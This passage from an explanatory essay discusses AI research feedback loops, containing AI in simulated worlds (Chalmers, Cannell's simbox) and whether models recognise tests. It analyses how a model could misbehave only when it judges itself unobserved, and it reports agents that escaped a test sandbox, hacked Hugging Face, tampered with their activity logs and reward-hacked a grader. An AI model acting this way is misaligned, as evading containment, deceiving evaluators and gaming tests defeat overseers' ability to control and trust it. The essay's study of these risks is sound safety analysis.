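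The first factor is again the returns to research effort, which they set at 1. The second, $u$, is the proportional gain in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. The 6.5, which comes from past AI models, is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. So the loop sustains itself if each point makes research at least 15% more productive.

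To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point was

$$4^{1/16} - 1 \approx 9\%$$

This is below 15%, and they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though apparently getting stronger.

The conclusion is uncertain because it depends on how much productivity rose and when. If productivity only doubled, the gain was 4% per point and the loop is far from sustaining itself. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and most of the gain may have come from the latest models. If the whole fourfold increase came in the last eight points, the gain was 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

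The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on $r$. It falls from 15% to 13% with $r = 1.2$, and to about 8% with $r = 1.9$, just below the estimated 9%. This comparison is rough because the estimates of $r$ include only researchers, while Cunningham and colleagues also include chips. The studies also aren't independent, since Whitfill helped produce the estimates of $r$, the study of chips and this calculation.

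AI appears to be speeding up AI research, but probably not yet by enough for the process to sustain itself, and nobody outside the laboratories seems able to tell how close it is. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not say how large the share was. Cunningham and colleagues have asked the companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI models. With those numbers, outsiders could estimate the gain per point and the threshold much more accurately.

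## Can a simulated world contain what is built in it?

If AI systems began to improve one another quickly, people would want to see how the new systems behaved before letting them affect anything important. In his 2009 talk, Chalmers called simulation the most likely route to superintelligence and also the safest, because people could watch from outside and then decide what to do.

### The leakproof singularity

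Wood recorded four conditions for Chalmers's "leakproof singularity":

- create AI in simulated worlds
- no "red pills", meaning no way for an inhabitant to leave, as the hero of *The Matrix* does by swallowing one
- no external input
- go slow

Chalmers considered the ban on input to the simulated world most important. An AI that doesn't know people exist can't set out to deceive them. People may watch it, but the simulation's inhabitants must not be able to detect how people react, because they could use those reactions to learn what influences people.

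In the 2010 paper, Chalmers gives up the strict version. He writes that a truly leakproof singularity is "impossible, or at least pointless", since information leaves the virtual world as soon as anyone observes it. Keeping information out is also difficult, because the world's design contains clues about its designers, and a superintelligence might find clues they had missed. He concludes that if such a system wants to escape, "it almost certainly will".

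He still recommends virtual worlds for the early stages, when AI is at or somewhat above human level. An AI in a virtual world could not at first harm people directly or compete with them for space and energy, as one with a robot body could. If it behaved well, people could allow it limited communication, and later give it physical devices and access to its own code. If it behaved badly, they could leave it in isolation. Switching the simulation off might be "a form of genocide" if its inhabitants were conscious, so he suggests slowing it down instead.

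The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that people should never release such an AI, even if it seemed benign. Chalmers doubted this in his 2012 reply, because somebody would probably build an unconfined AI smarter than humans anyway, and it would be better if the first one were benign. On this view, a simulated world is for testing an AI before its release rather than confining it permanently.

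### Useful answers are leaks

An AI is useful to the people outside only if it sends something out, but any answer it sends can influence whoever reads it. The extent of that influence depends partly on how much the AI can send. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a score from 0 to 100 carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits, and a 2,000-word report carries about 20,000 bits, assuming roughly ten bits a word.

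An AI that can output only one bit has little room to persuade anyone, but it also can't explain how to make a vaccine. If it can write a report, it can do both, for instance by describing the diseases it would cure if people gave it access to the internet. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence would easily find words that persuaded them. It wouldn't need to talk to anyone if it had read enough human writing to predict how the people watching would respond to its behaviour.

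The dilemma is less serious when a program can check the answer. If a contained AI proves a theorem in a formal language, a proof checker can check the proof, and people need only learn whether it passed. No program can check a drug this way, so somebody has to make it and give it to patients, and a single wrong "yes" about its safety could kill them.

Restricting an AI's input also limits the problems it can solve. An AI needs accurate information about human cells to design medicines, and it would learn a good deal about the people outside from an accurate simulation of those cells. Making a simulated world more useful for real problems therefore tends to make it less leakproof.

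### Minds that have never heard of us

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Jacob Cannell, a programmer who writes about AI and the brain, proposed containing AIs more through their ignorance than through barriers. He suggested raising a community of AIs in a virtual world where they would rationally believe they were human. They wouldn't try to escape because they wouldn't think they were confined. The operators could read their thoughts and pause or rewind the world.

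One commenter compared this to a group of ten-year-olds trying to fool a brilliant and manipulative adult. Cannell replied that confining an AI that knows about its keepers is a different problem from confining one that doesn't know it is in a box.

He also wanted the AIs to do useful research on brains and computers. This raises the usefulness dilemma again, because AIs that studied both might work out what they were. He considered separating the research, so that in one world computers lagged far behind and in another brains seemed far more powerful than they are. But he admitted that too many such changes would make the research less useful to us.

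His 2022 proposal, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, mostly avoids this difficulty by requiring much less of the simulation. A "simbox", short for simulation sandbox, would test whether a design for an AI produces minds that care about others. In the riskiest cases, only the score would leave the simulation. The developers would then train a new AI of the same design outside the simulation, with real-world knowledge, so the test might add only one training run to the project.

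The agents would grow up in a fantasy world, with magic in place of technology and no words for "computer" or "simulation". The designers would put an agent in situations where its interests conflict with those of others, and panels of people would score what it does. The agents would never learn their scores, so training couldn't teach them to please the judges. In the final test, an agent that had won supreme power would have to choose between giving up its life to resurrect and empower everybody else and keeping its power forever at their expense.

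Cannell expects religion to cause more trouble than escape attempts. A selfish agent that believes in divine judgement has a reason to behave well, so the judges can learn little from its good conduct. In 2010 he considered using heaven and hell to motivate the AIs, but by 2022 he wanted worlds without any divine judgement of how agents treat one another.

He also warns against using a simbox to test a moderately superhuman AI that has absorbed much of the internet, because the AI might be hard to contain and its awareness of the simulation could spoil the test.

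### What the fantasy world can't test

Suppose a design makes the generous choice in all of 100 worlds. Since

$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

the developers could be about 95% confident that it would choose badly in no more than 3% of similar worlds. The real world isn't similar, however. An AI trained outside would know about computers and stock markets, and would deal with human beings instead of simulated villagers. Whether its kindness survived that change is another question of transfer, and no number of fantasy worlds would answer it.

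The test also can't easily cover an AI that becomes much more intelligent. If an agent brews a potion that doubles its intelligence, the computer has to run a mind twice as intelligent, and the developers may not know how to build one. If they do know, they would probably have used the better design from the start. Developers could give an agent power over its world in a simbox much more easily than they could make it superintelligent.

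### Making an AI doubt that the world is real

A different proposal would use simulation to restrain an AI after its release. Developers would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When it reached the real world, it might suspect that it was in another simulation and behave well in case its makers were watching.

*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this plan wouldn't work. The real world is far larger and more detailed than any simulation people could build. It contains much more computing power than the AI needs to run, and its history, unlike the world of Minecraft, explains how the AI came to exist. It also responds in ways that are hard to fake. If a superintelligence makes a clever stock trade, a billion trades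 by human-level minds may follow within a day, and developers would have trouble inventing them.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the AI starts out thinking that the odds are 999 to 1 against its surroundings being real. It then makes ten independent observations, each five times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds become

$$\frac{5^{10}}{999} \approx 9{,}800 \text{ to } 1$$

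in favour of reality. The weak point is the word "independent", because a designer able to fake one of these observations might be able to fake several. But the designers would have to fake everything that a very intelligent system thought of checking.

This is a convincing reply to the nested simulations, but it doesn't refute Cannell. An agent that has known only one fantasy world has nothing to compare it with. It might notice that its world doesn't explain its own mind, particularly if, as in Chalmers's simplified worlds, the inhabitants have no brains. But people couldn't explain their minds for most of history either, and few concluded that they were simulated. The reply is stronger once Cannell's developers train the same design outside the simulation. The new AI could learn that its predecessors had lived in a simulation and that it did not, so their good conduct would be reassuring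 only if it came from motives that this knowledge wouldn't change.

### How often models recognise a test

Today's leading language models break Cannell's rule because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone tests them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models had to classify 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use.

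Their measure is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The models may be responding partly to writing style, since all the models that Li and colleagues compared tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more like real use.

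A score of 0.89 still leaves many mistakes. A model would score roughly that if it recognised 80% of tests and mistook 20% of real conversations for tests. If it misbehaved whenever it thought it wasn't in a test, it would misbehave in a fifth of all tests, and its developers would soon notice. A more cautious model would be harder to catch. If its ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, it could misbehave only when it was surest that it wasn't in a test, which would be in just 1% of tests but about 28% of real conversations.

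These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts and real prompts produce distinguishable activity inside six openly available models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed internal signs of suspecting a test in about 29% of the records from its main behavioural tests.

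Recognising a test seems to have had only a modest effect on models' behaviour so far. Zvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed that model's internal signals of being in a test. The model became somewhat more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, but most other results changed little. Anthropic notes that recognising a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also help in real use. Anthropic later reported "concerning hints" of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.8, again with only modest effects on its behaviour.

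### Agents that got out of a test

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. That belief can be wrong if the test environment has a path to the internet.

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. METR investigated and judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's grader worked, so it looks like reward hacking on a much larger scale.

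The incident shows that today's agents can get out of a test environment meant to contain them. It doesn't show how often this happens, because that would require knowing how many similar tests stayed contained. It supports Cannell's warning more than it counts against his proposal, since his agents would know nothing about networks, software, the internet or hacking, while these agents knew about all of them and were given a test that called for hacking.

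Nobody has raised a human-level AI entirely inside a simulated world, so there is no direct evidence of how well ignorance of the outside world would contain one. Simpler programs show that ignorance wouldn't prevent every failure. The evolved braking programs exploited a numerical overflow without any knowledge of computers. An agent in a fantasy world could stumble on a flaw in the same way, for instance while experimenting with magic. Reaching the internet from there would probably take many more steps, and an agent that didn't know the internet existed would have no sign that it was getting closer.

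It would also be hard to keep the agents ignorant. People would have to repair the simulation while it ran, and Cannell suggests that they might enter it as characters to guide the agents' early training. He expects language models to help generate the landscapes and villagers, but those models were trained on text from the internet, so a villager might mention a computer.

A developer who tried this could not use the human writing that today's leading models depend on. The superlearner that Silver wants to build might suit a simbox better, since it would start without human data. But Silver and Sutton also want their agents to learn from the real world, and an agent that did would lose the ignorance that Cannell's test relies on.
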